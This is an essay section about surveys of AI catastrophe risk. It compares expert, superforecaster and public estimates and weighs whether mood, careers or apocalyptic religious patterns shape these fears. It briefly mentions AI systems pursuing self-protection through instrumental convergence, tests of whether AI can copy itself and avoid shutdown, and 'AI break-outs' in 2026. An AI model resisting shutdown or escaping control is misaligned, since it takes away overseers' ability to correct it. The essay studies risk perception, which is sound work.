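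None of these surveys asked people in many countries for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If one did, differences between countries could not reflect differences in the risk of human extinction, because an AI that ended humanity would reach every country. Estimates of flooding, by contrast, should differ between Bangladesh and Canada because the risk does. Any gap in the extinction estimates would have to come from information, values, mood or the survey itself, and a survey that also asked about general optimism, news habits and knowledge of AI could begin to separate these causes.

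## Are experts free of these influences?

Research on older hazards shows that experts' employers, political views and feelings can affect how they judge risk, even though they know far more about their subject than the public does.

In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic asked American toxicologists and members of the public to respond to the same statements about chemicals. The toxicologists understood much better than the public that harm depends on the dose. But they disagreed sharply with one another about whether animal tests can predict harm to people, and those who worked for industry saw chemicals as safer than those in universities and government did. Their salaries may have influenced the industry toxicologists. They may also have known more about how factories handle chemicals, or companies may have hired people who were already less worried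 about chemicals.

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed about a thousand scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more danger in nuclear power and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, university scientists saw more danger than business consultants. Frances Lynn (1986) found that workplace-health specialists in industry were more conservative than those in universities and government, and tended to choose scientific assumptions that made a substance less likely to count as dangerous.

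Slovic and three co-authors tested whether feelings influence experts' risk judgments by surveying members of the British Toxicological Society. The toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of exposure to less than a hundredth of the amount that would begin to concern a regulator. Such a small dose of any of the chemicals should be nearly harmless, so feelings about the chemical should not affect the judgment. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as bad, with a median correlation of −0.50 between the two ratings.

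Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001) reviewed nine studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. Many of the studies compared experts, mostly well-educated men, with a more mixed public, so some differences that researchers attributed to expertise may have been sex differences. Feelings may influence AI researchers even more, because they have nothing like records of poisonings to check their estimates against.

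### Five surveys of AI experts

Grace and colleagues collected probabilities from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, but asked an open question about what worried them most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers. Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts which safety ideas they knew and what they thought of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the latest forecasts from its monthly panel. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, 59 attendees gave estimates.

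| Survey | When and whom | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023, 2,778 AI authors | Chance of "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same survey, random subsets | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
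| Karanam | Published in 2025, over 4,000 AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | Published in 2025, 111 AI experts | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| Summit attendees | February 2026, 59 people | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May to June 2026, AI experts on its panel | Chance by 2100 that AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

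The questions cover different outcomes. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would count for Grace and colleagues but not for the panel. If AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed a billion people, that would count for the panel, though not as extinction. The summit question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war.

Grace and colleagues deliberately worded the question differently for two groups. One estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and the other the chance that people's inability to control AI would do so. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second group's estimates should have been lower. Instead, 51% of that group gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of the first group. Chance could explain this 4-point gap, but because people answer in round numbers, the gap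 was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%. The median is therefore a poor measure of small differences between groups of experts.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the survey replied, and the frightened ones may have been more likely to answer. To reduce this problem, the team paid $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also compared public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. Seniority made little difference to the answers, though, and only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners didn't dominate the survey. The comparison can't show whether the people who didn't reply were calmer, because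 nobody knows their estimates.

The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among researchers in both industry and universities, so the split by employer that Kraus and her colleagues found among toxicologists did not appear. The median was 10% for people who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Culture could produce this gap, but so could the habit of answering in round numbers.

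Far fewer researchers raised extinction in answer to University College London's open question. Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that 3.4% of respondents worried about existential risk, while 5.1% worried about hype. Adding the answers about controlling AI (4.0%) and about people losing their power to act (1.0%) to those about existential risk gives at most 8.4%, because one answer could count under several topics. When Grace and colleagues listed a catastrophe caused by an AI system with badly set goals, more than 30% of researchers said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, which is a fair reading of what comes to mind first. But a researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe decades from now could reasonably name fake videos as her main worry today.

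Field found that only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read more of them.

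In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario for 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario AI can match or surpass the best people. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. They were evidently willing to give estimates well below 1%, which most members of the public avoid.

The experts were also more worried than the public about smaller disasters. They put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. Superforecasters put it at 70%, and the public's median was 35%.

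The 59 summit attendees gave by far the highest estimates. Their lowest estimate, 5%, equaled the median among the AI authors, and nine of them gave 70% or more. Attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

These figures include no responses from AI authors after October 2023. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, ran another survey in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. When someone asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, but they do not seem to have appeared since.

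### Earlier dates, the same 5%

Two surveys of researchers who had published on AI, in the summer of 2022 and October 2023, provide a natural test of whether mood affects expert estimates. Between the surveys, ChatGPT was released, two warning letters were widely publicised and Americans' concern about AI jumped.

Researchers also came to expect faster AI progress. In 2022 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave the same chance by 2047. Yet their median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both years, as in 2016. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

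The researchers' average probabilities for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly. If the public's alarm had spread to them, their probability for extremely bad outcomes should have risen. A more cheerful mood could explain why that probability fell, but it should also have raised their probability for extremely good outcomes. They seem to have become a little less extreme in both directions.

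The result still has several possible explanations. The question told people to assume that such machines would exist at some point, so a researcher who now expected them sooner had no logical need to change her answer unless she thought safety depended on having enough time to prepare. In that case, she should have raised it. Many members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel apparently do think speed matters, since their estimates were five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. But they answered for both scenarios in one survey, and seeing them together may have encouraged different numbers.

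A steady 5% might also express an attitude more than a calculation. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously could write 5% every time, whatever had happened in AI that year. In that case the test shows that the passing alarm of 2023 had little effect, but it can't detect feelings that last for a decade, because a researcher who had always been uneasy about AI would be uneasy in both surveys.

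Different people also answered each time. In 2023, respondents who had published in the two conferences used for the 2022 survey had about the same views as the wider sample, so inviting a broader group probably didn't matter much. But only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If sceptics got bored and quit early in 2022, the mean for that year was too high and some of the fall didn't reflect a change in opinion.

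The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panel members' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 with their forecasts from nine months earlier, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved (7.18 to 7.25). Asking the same panel about catastrophe each year would be a much better test of mood's influence than the two surveys of authors.

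### Specialists against superforecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. Catastrophe here means an event, from any cause, that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Knowledge of AI may explain only part of that gap. Grace and colleagues report that AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. But specialists in nuclear weapons and biological threats, who had no particular expertise in AI, gave 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure. Fifteen people who studied existential risk in general gave the highest median, 4.75%. The groups were small, so the order among the specialists could be due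 to chance, but the gap between the nuclear and biological specialists and the superforecasters probably was not.

About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of this movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The specialists may have learned good arguments there or adopted the views of their friends.

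In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Johnson and Tversky's sad stories similarly raised readers' estimates of deaths from unrelated causes. The tournament pattern could come from a gloomy temperament, from different ways of using small percentages, or from a reasonable belief that governments handle all such dangers badly. AI could also help people make biological weapons, which links two of the risks directly.

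Some participants later blamed the format for how few minds the tournament had changed. People argued in written threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. Feedback could take more than a week, and one participant had forgotten his reasoning by the time it came. Another suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Just over half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the people who stayed may have been unusual. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence of fixed feelings than it would have been if everyone had talked face to face.

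On the tournament's resolved questions, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the average probability each group gave to the actual results on four measures of AI progress, which was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for specialists. On MMLU, a test of university-level knowledge, for example, superforecasters gave the actual result a 7.2% chance and specialists gave it 25%.

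The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, but they also expected more progress in other technologies. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Specialists may expect rapid change in whatever field they know, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on carbon capture. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Most individuals in both groups did worse than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about slow trends and rare events.

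A careful forecaster would learn from that record to expect the world to stay much the same. That expectation worked well for the superforecasters on most subjects but failed on AI, and it can't help much in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that would have no precedent.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller project to find out exactly what the two sides disagreed about. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

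The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. A takeover that left billions of people comfortable would not count. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Neither side had misunderstood the other. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates the most. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 3.37% if they found it and lower it to 0.41% if they did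 not. The average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, equals her current estimate:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They could expect the answer to reduce the typical gap between the sceptical and concerned groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

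Some of the disagreement came from general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which more intelligent animals, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Neither view is an emotion, and a person could hold either for good reasons. But these beliefs existed before the debate about AI, and arguments about AI could hardly change them.

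The AI break-outs of summer 2026 have made the sceptics' interest in real demonstrations easier to test. If the eleven sceptics gave their estimates again and the numbers had not changed at all, that would suggest something other than a lack of demonstrations had kept the estimates low.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. It could also be conformity, and the project could not tell which it was. The organisers also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often. Some early readers of the report suggested that the concerned group might be more open to unusual ideas, but this is a guess, since nobody gave the participants a personality test.

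Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The same reasoning could explain part of the fall in the AI authors' mean estimate that year.

Many sceptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The two camps may have differed more in their estimates than in how much they cared.

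### Experts and the public on the same scenarios

Comparisons of experts with the public usually rely on answers to different questions. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) avoided this by asking 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany and the Netherlands, to rate the 71 statements from their German survey on the same scale, from −100% to +100%. A journal published the study in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

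| In ten years, AI… | Will it happen? Experts | Will it happen? Public | Overall, experts | Overall, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0% | −19.8% | −80.8% | −43.4% |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7% | −11.6% | −78.3% | −42.8% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2% | +18.1% | −50.8% | −45.8% |
| independently drives automobiles | +60.2% | +68.9% | +50.0% | +3.6% |

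The experts thought the three frightening outcomes were much less likely than the public did, but they judged them no less bad, and two of them much worse. Each person rated only 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each one, but the gaps in expected likelihood are probably too large to be due to chance. The experts' low estimates also don't contradict the 5% figures from AI authors, since someone can be sure that AI will not destroy humanity within ten years and still see a 5% chance in the long run.

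People who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful, as the affect heuristic predicts, but the correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Experts seem to be better at judging risk and usefulness separately, perhaps because they know particular systems that are both useful and dangerous.

But experts who viewed the developments more favourably also thought them more likely to happen (0.39), while among the public there was almost no connection (0.04). Experts may expect what they hope for, or those who know most about what AI can do may both like it and expect more of it. Expectation is the rating closest to a probability, so this is a reason not to assume that expertise removes feeling from estimates of how likely AI catastrophe is.

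The experts also differed from the public in ways unrelated to AI. About 78% of them were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Rowe and Wright's objection to the older studies therefore applies to this comparison too.

### Self-selection and careers

Some influences affect experts much more than the public, because experts chose their field and make a living from it. Self-selection alone could produce the high estimates at the summit.

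Suppose 10,000 AI researchers have all read the same arguments, and 9,000 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 2% while the other 1,000 put it at 25%. If 1% of the calm researchers and 20% of the worried ones go to work on AI safety, the safety field will have 90 people who say 2% and 200 who say 25%. Its median estimate will be 25%, while the median among the other 9,710 researchers will be 2%. The medians differ because worried researchers were more likely to go into safety, even though nobody changed their mind or learned anything from working on it.

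In this example, self-selection greatly changes the worried share in the small field, but in the large one the share falls only from 10% to about 8%. For the same reason, career choice probably distorts the survey of AI authors less than the survey of summit attendees. The survey of AI authors could still miss worried people who decided never to work on AI.

Safety researchers may also have higher estimates because they have thought more about the risk. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about AI risk because they are already worried. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking students for estimates before they choose a specialism and again five years later. If prior worry explains the gap,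 the students who go into safety should start with higher estimates than the others and stay about the same.

Social circles can push estimates either way. A safety researcher whose colleagues say 25% may feel naive saying 1%, while a university researcher may feel foolish saying 25%. Of the AI authors, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, so someone who shares those concerns may keep quiet around such colleagues. Field describes online debate in which people call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", so each side has a reason to avoid sounding like the other. Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure and may therefore be a better guide to what experts believe than interviews and public statements.

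Money and pride could also push experts' estimates in either direction. A safety researcher's salary and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real, and an engineer may enjoy believing that she is building the most powerful technology in history. But she may also own shares in her company and not want to think that her life's work could kill people. The surveys did not measure any of these motives. The median estimate was the same in industry and universities, which suggests that income from AI does not have a large effect overall, but "industry" includes people at banks and car makers as well as at the companies building the most advanced systems.

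Superforecasters have their own incentive to give low estimates, because their reputation depends on their scores. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, a forecaster who said 0.38% scores about 0.00001 and one who said 20% scores 0.04. The second forecaster would score better only if AI had caused extinction, and then nobody would be alive to calculate the scores.

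The institute knew about this problem and tried to get around it in the tournament by paying bonuses to people who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. These bonuses can be paid without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. But they reward knowing what a group thinks, which may have little to do with whether the group is right. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every cause.

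## Is expecting an AI catastrophe like expecting the end of the world?

Employers, friends and careers can push an expert's estimate up or down, but some critics think the fear of AI comes from a much older expectation that the world will end soon. People have held that expectation for thousands of years, and the world has never ended. If the fear of AI is only its latest form, the critics argue, warnings about AI deserve about as much attention as the earlier warnings did.

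Scholars call a belief apocalyptic if it holds that the world as we know it will soon end, through divine or human action. Many people with such beliefs look forward to the end because they think a better world will follow.

### When people start expecting the end

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn studied European sects and revolts from the eleventh to the sixteenth century whose members awaited a thousand-year kingdom of the saints on earth. He found that followers came mostly from places such as the Rhine valley and the Low Countries, where population and trade had grown quickly and many people lived as day labourers or beggars, with no guild or family to fall back on. Peasants with a plot of land and relatives nearby rarely joined, however poor they were. When plague or famine frightened the rootless poor, a prophet, often a lapsed monk or priest, could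 win them over by explaining their suffering and giving them a role in what was to come. In 1348 and 1349, as the Black Death spread, thousands of flagellants marched between German towns, whipping themselves to turn away God's anger.

In *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974), the political scientist Michael Barkun argued that apocalyptic movements need several disasters in succession, a prophecy that people already half know, a leader who applies it to their troubles, and a fairly isolated and close-knit population. After a single flood or earthquake, neighbours usually help each other and then carry on as before. Barkun later used this account to explain why many farmers in upstate New York joined the Millerites in the 1840s, after living through the failed harvest of 1816, cholera in 1832 and a financial crash in 1837. The Millerites followed the Baptist preacher William Miller in expecting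 Christ's return, and finally settled on 22 October 1844 as the date.

Neither account fits the people with the highest estimates of AI catastrophe. AI safety researchers tend to be well paid, and they had not been ruined by a string of disasters before they began to worry. This counts only slightly in their favour, because people also come to such beliefs without hardship. Bernard McGinn, another historian, has shown that many medieval writers on the end of the world were learned clerics who used prophecy to support popes and emperors.

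Barkun's account might fit the public better. Americans went through a pandemic and a burst of inflation shortly before worry about AI jumped in 2023, and they already knew the story of rebellious machines from films. But such a fit is easy to find in hindsight, and consumer sentiment was improving when worry jumped.

Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, distinguished two kinds of expectation. Catastrophic millennialists think people are so corrupt that only the violent destruction of this world can make room for a better one. Progressive millennialists think people can gradually bring about a better world by working with a divine plan. A group can move from one view towards the other. The leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo first taught that enough enlightened followers could prevent a nuclear war. After voters and neighbours rejected the sect, he taught that war was inevitable,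 and in 1995 his followers released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

People who expect AI to abolish disease and death resemble progressive millennialists. Those who expect it to kill everyone don't fit either type of millennialism, because they think nothing good would follow. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik's term "avertive apocalypticism" comes closer. It describes the belief that catastrophe is near but that the right actions can still prevent it. The term covers the flagellants and campaigners for a treaty to halt AI. It also roughly covers doctors who want governments to stockpile vaccines before the next pandemic, so it is little help in judging whether a fear is reasonable.

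### After the date passes

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, posing as believers. According to their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the group made little effort to recruit members before that date. When neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the members began to seek publicity.

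Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy finds it painful to admit that it was false. Winning converts eases the pain, because a belief seems truer when more people share it. The book lists five conditions for believers to seek converts after a prophecy fails. They must be deeply convinced, must have done something that is hard to undo, and must have the support of other believers. The prophecy must also be specific enough to fail, and it must fail unmistakably.

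In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false. Martin and her chief followers, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, had sought recruits for months before the prophecy failed. They sent out press releases, published messages in magazines, planned a book and worked hard to convert visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, the group dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

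The psychologists also helped cause the events they reported. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers did not come, he walked out of the house, told Charles Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead said he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message that the world had been spared.

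In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas agrees that the study had ethical problems but finds Kelly's focus on recruitment too narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. All three went on studying messages from aliens, and Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. Kelly answers that only belief in the particular prophecy counts, since a Christian could give up Miller's date without giving up Christianity.

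*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends the theory more than it defends the book. It notes that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would be permanent, and that thousands of experiments have tested dissonance since. In one, Christians who accepted as true an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed in his divinity more strongly.

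Dissonance may well be real, but the evidence that movements thrive on failed prophecies is weak. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prophecy brought no surge in recruitment and often reduced it. Scholars may also have overestimated how many movements survive, because sects that collapse leave little trace and few members to interview. An influential review from 1985 gave five examples of survival. According to Kelly, two of those groups fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

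The disagreement between Kelly and Gulyas would come up again if a dated AI forecast failed. A forecaster might expect AI to seize control in 2030, see nothing of the kind happen by 2031, and still think AI is dangerous. Like Martin, she would have dropped the date and kept the general view. Whether that looks stubborn depends on whether the general view had any support besides the date.

Most people who worry about AI catastrophe give a probability instead of a date, so a quiet decade cannot prove them wrong. It should still change their minds somewhat. Suppose a researcher is evenly split between two theories, one of which gives a 50% chance that AI will take control within ten years while leaving most people alive, and the other a 1% chance. Her overall estimate is 25.5%. If ten years pass without a takeover, the first theory has done worse, and its share of her confidence should fall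 from a half to

0.5 × 0.50 ÷ (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 34%

If the theories give the same chances for the next decade, her new estimate is about 17%. Someone who still said 25.5%, with no new evidence of danger, would be acting a little like the believers in Festinger's book.

### One American in three

Belief in the end of the world is common outside sects. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion. Nearly a third of these Americans believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

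Earlier research had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues wrote a 25-item questionnaire that measures five dimensions of belief in the end of the world. Each participant then rated how severe one of five kinds of global risk was (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending 10% of the country's GDP. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) and *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026) describe the results.

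| Dimension | What it measures | People who scored high on it |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Saw the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Were less willing to support extreme measures |
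| Personal control | How much influence the person feels they have over it | Tolerated more risk and were more willing to support extreme measures |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk and were more willing to support extreme measures |

The last result puzzled the researchers because someone who welcomes the end has little reason to support drastic steps to prevent it. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain the result.

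These beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. By the formula used for the Clearer Thinking survey, knowing a person's beliefs makes the typical error in guessing their severity rating about 8% smaller. That is a respectable result for a survey about attitudes, but people who share these beliefs still disagree widely about how severe the risks are.

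StudyFinds compares the 15% with a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism, but the two percentages measure different things. The passage from the paper quoted in IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* shows that the smaller figure is the share of end-of-world beliefs that politics explains. The comparison therefore does not show that such beliefs matter more than politics for perceived risk.

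The study also cannot show that the beliefs cause the perceptions of risk, because Billet and colleagues measured both at one time and changed neither. Some deeper trait could produce both, though the results held after adjusting for neuroticism and conservatism. The cause could also run the other way. Someone who has concluded from reading about AI that it will probably kill everyone by 2060 will score high on closeness and on human cause, and will rate technological risk as severe. Researchers could look for this by checking whether people who expect the end soon also rate a debt crisis as worse. A general expectation of doom should raise both ratings, while a specific fear of AI should raise mainly the technological one.

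AI was one example within the technological category, alongside disinformation, and about 280 people would have answered about that category. No participant gave a probability of AI catastrophe. Participants also meant different things by "the end". Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others a comet destroying the Earth. Someone who expects Christ to return and renew the world next year would count towards the one-third, even if they expected no AI catastrophe.

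The study suggests that some respondents to AI polls probably already think the end is near, and that they may be readier than others to call any catastrophe likely. It is unknown whether this adds one percentage point or ten to the share who expect extinction from AI.

### Does AI doom follow a religious script?

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there. In the AI version, people frustrated by the limits of their bodies copy their minds into machines and become immortal in a virtual world.

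Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to people who fear AI, and concludes that the similarities make their warnings "of less concern in the making of policy". The argument has three steps:

1. The expectation of an AI catastrophe has the same structure as religious expectations of the end.
2. Beliefs with that structure come from needs and fears, and have always failed.
3. The expectation of an AI catastrophe therefore deserves a discount.

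Thelot supports the first step with a sequence of six stages found in most such stories. It is useful to fit the same stages to a scientific warning that turned out to be right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | The ozone layer |
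|---|---|---|
| A soiled world | People have imperfect bodies and minds | A wasteful society pollutes the air for convenience |
| Prophecy | AI will free us from our bodies | Molina and Rowland issue their warning in 1974 |
| Tribulation | People lose jobs and society is upended | More people will get skin cancer and cataracts |
| Threat to survival | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | Crops and ocean life could fail without the shield |
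| Intervention | Researchers solve the alignment problem | Governments agree to phase out the gases in 1987 |
| Utopia | An age of abundance and digital life | The layer heals, over most of the world by about 2040 |

The ozone story fits the stages about as well as the AI story does, and scientists confirmed the damage over Antarctica in 1985. Almost any warning that asks people to act will include a present problem, a coming danger and a better future if they listen, so we can't use such a general resemblance to tell true warnings from false ones.

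Thelot's AI version also combines the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. Optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predict that AI will free us from our bodies, while people who want to stop or slow the technology warn that it threatens our survival. Thelot describes the cataclysm as both inevitable and necessary for paradise. Few people who fear AI see it that way. Nate Soares and his co-author wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to persuade people to prevent a catastrophe that, in their account, no chosen few would survive.

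Geraci's evidence is more specific than Thelot's, because the hope of living forever in a new body was rare among ozone scientists. But it concerns the hopes of AI enthusiasts, and even there the match depends partly on using words loosely. Jews under Roman rule were alienated by conquest and persecution, whereas the writers Geraci studied were frustrated that bodies age and die.

Some people in AI safety resemble believers more closely. They expect either extinction or an almost perfect world within their lifetimes, think a small number of people will decide which, and spend much of their time with others who agree. These traits match several of Thelot's stages. Critics would have a stronger case if they showed that people with all these traits give higher estimates of catastrophe than colleagues who accept only the technical arguments.

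According to Religion News Service, the science writer Adam Becker argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who predict salvation, since both make AI seem immensely powerful. This may be a good reason to ask who profits from a warning, but a warning that benefits a company can still be true.

### The record of failed forecasts

The second step makes two claims, that apocalyptic beliefs come from needs and fears and that they have always been wrong. The first has some support. Billet thinks that expecting the end of the world helps people cope with uncertainty, particularly if they believe they have a part to play and that a utopia will follow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone gets no comfort from that ending, but may get a sense of purpose from trying to prevent it.

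Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The list would contain only failures even if the forecasters had been excellent, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that such predictions have always failed.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Suppose the list held 200 separate forecasts of literal extinction, each with a 5% chance of being right. The chance of humanity surviving all of them would be

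0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 28,500

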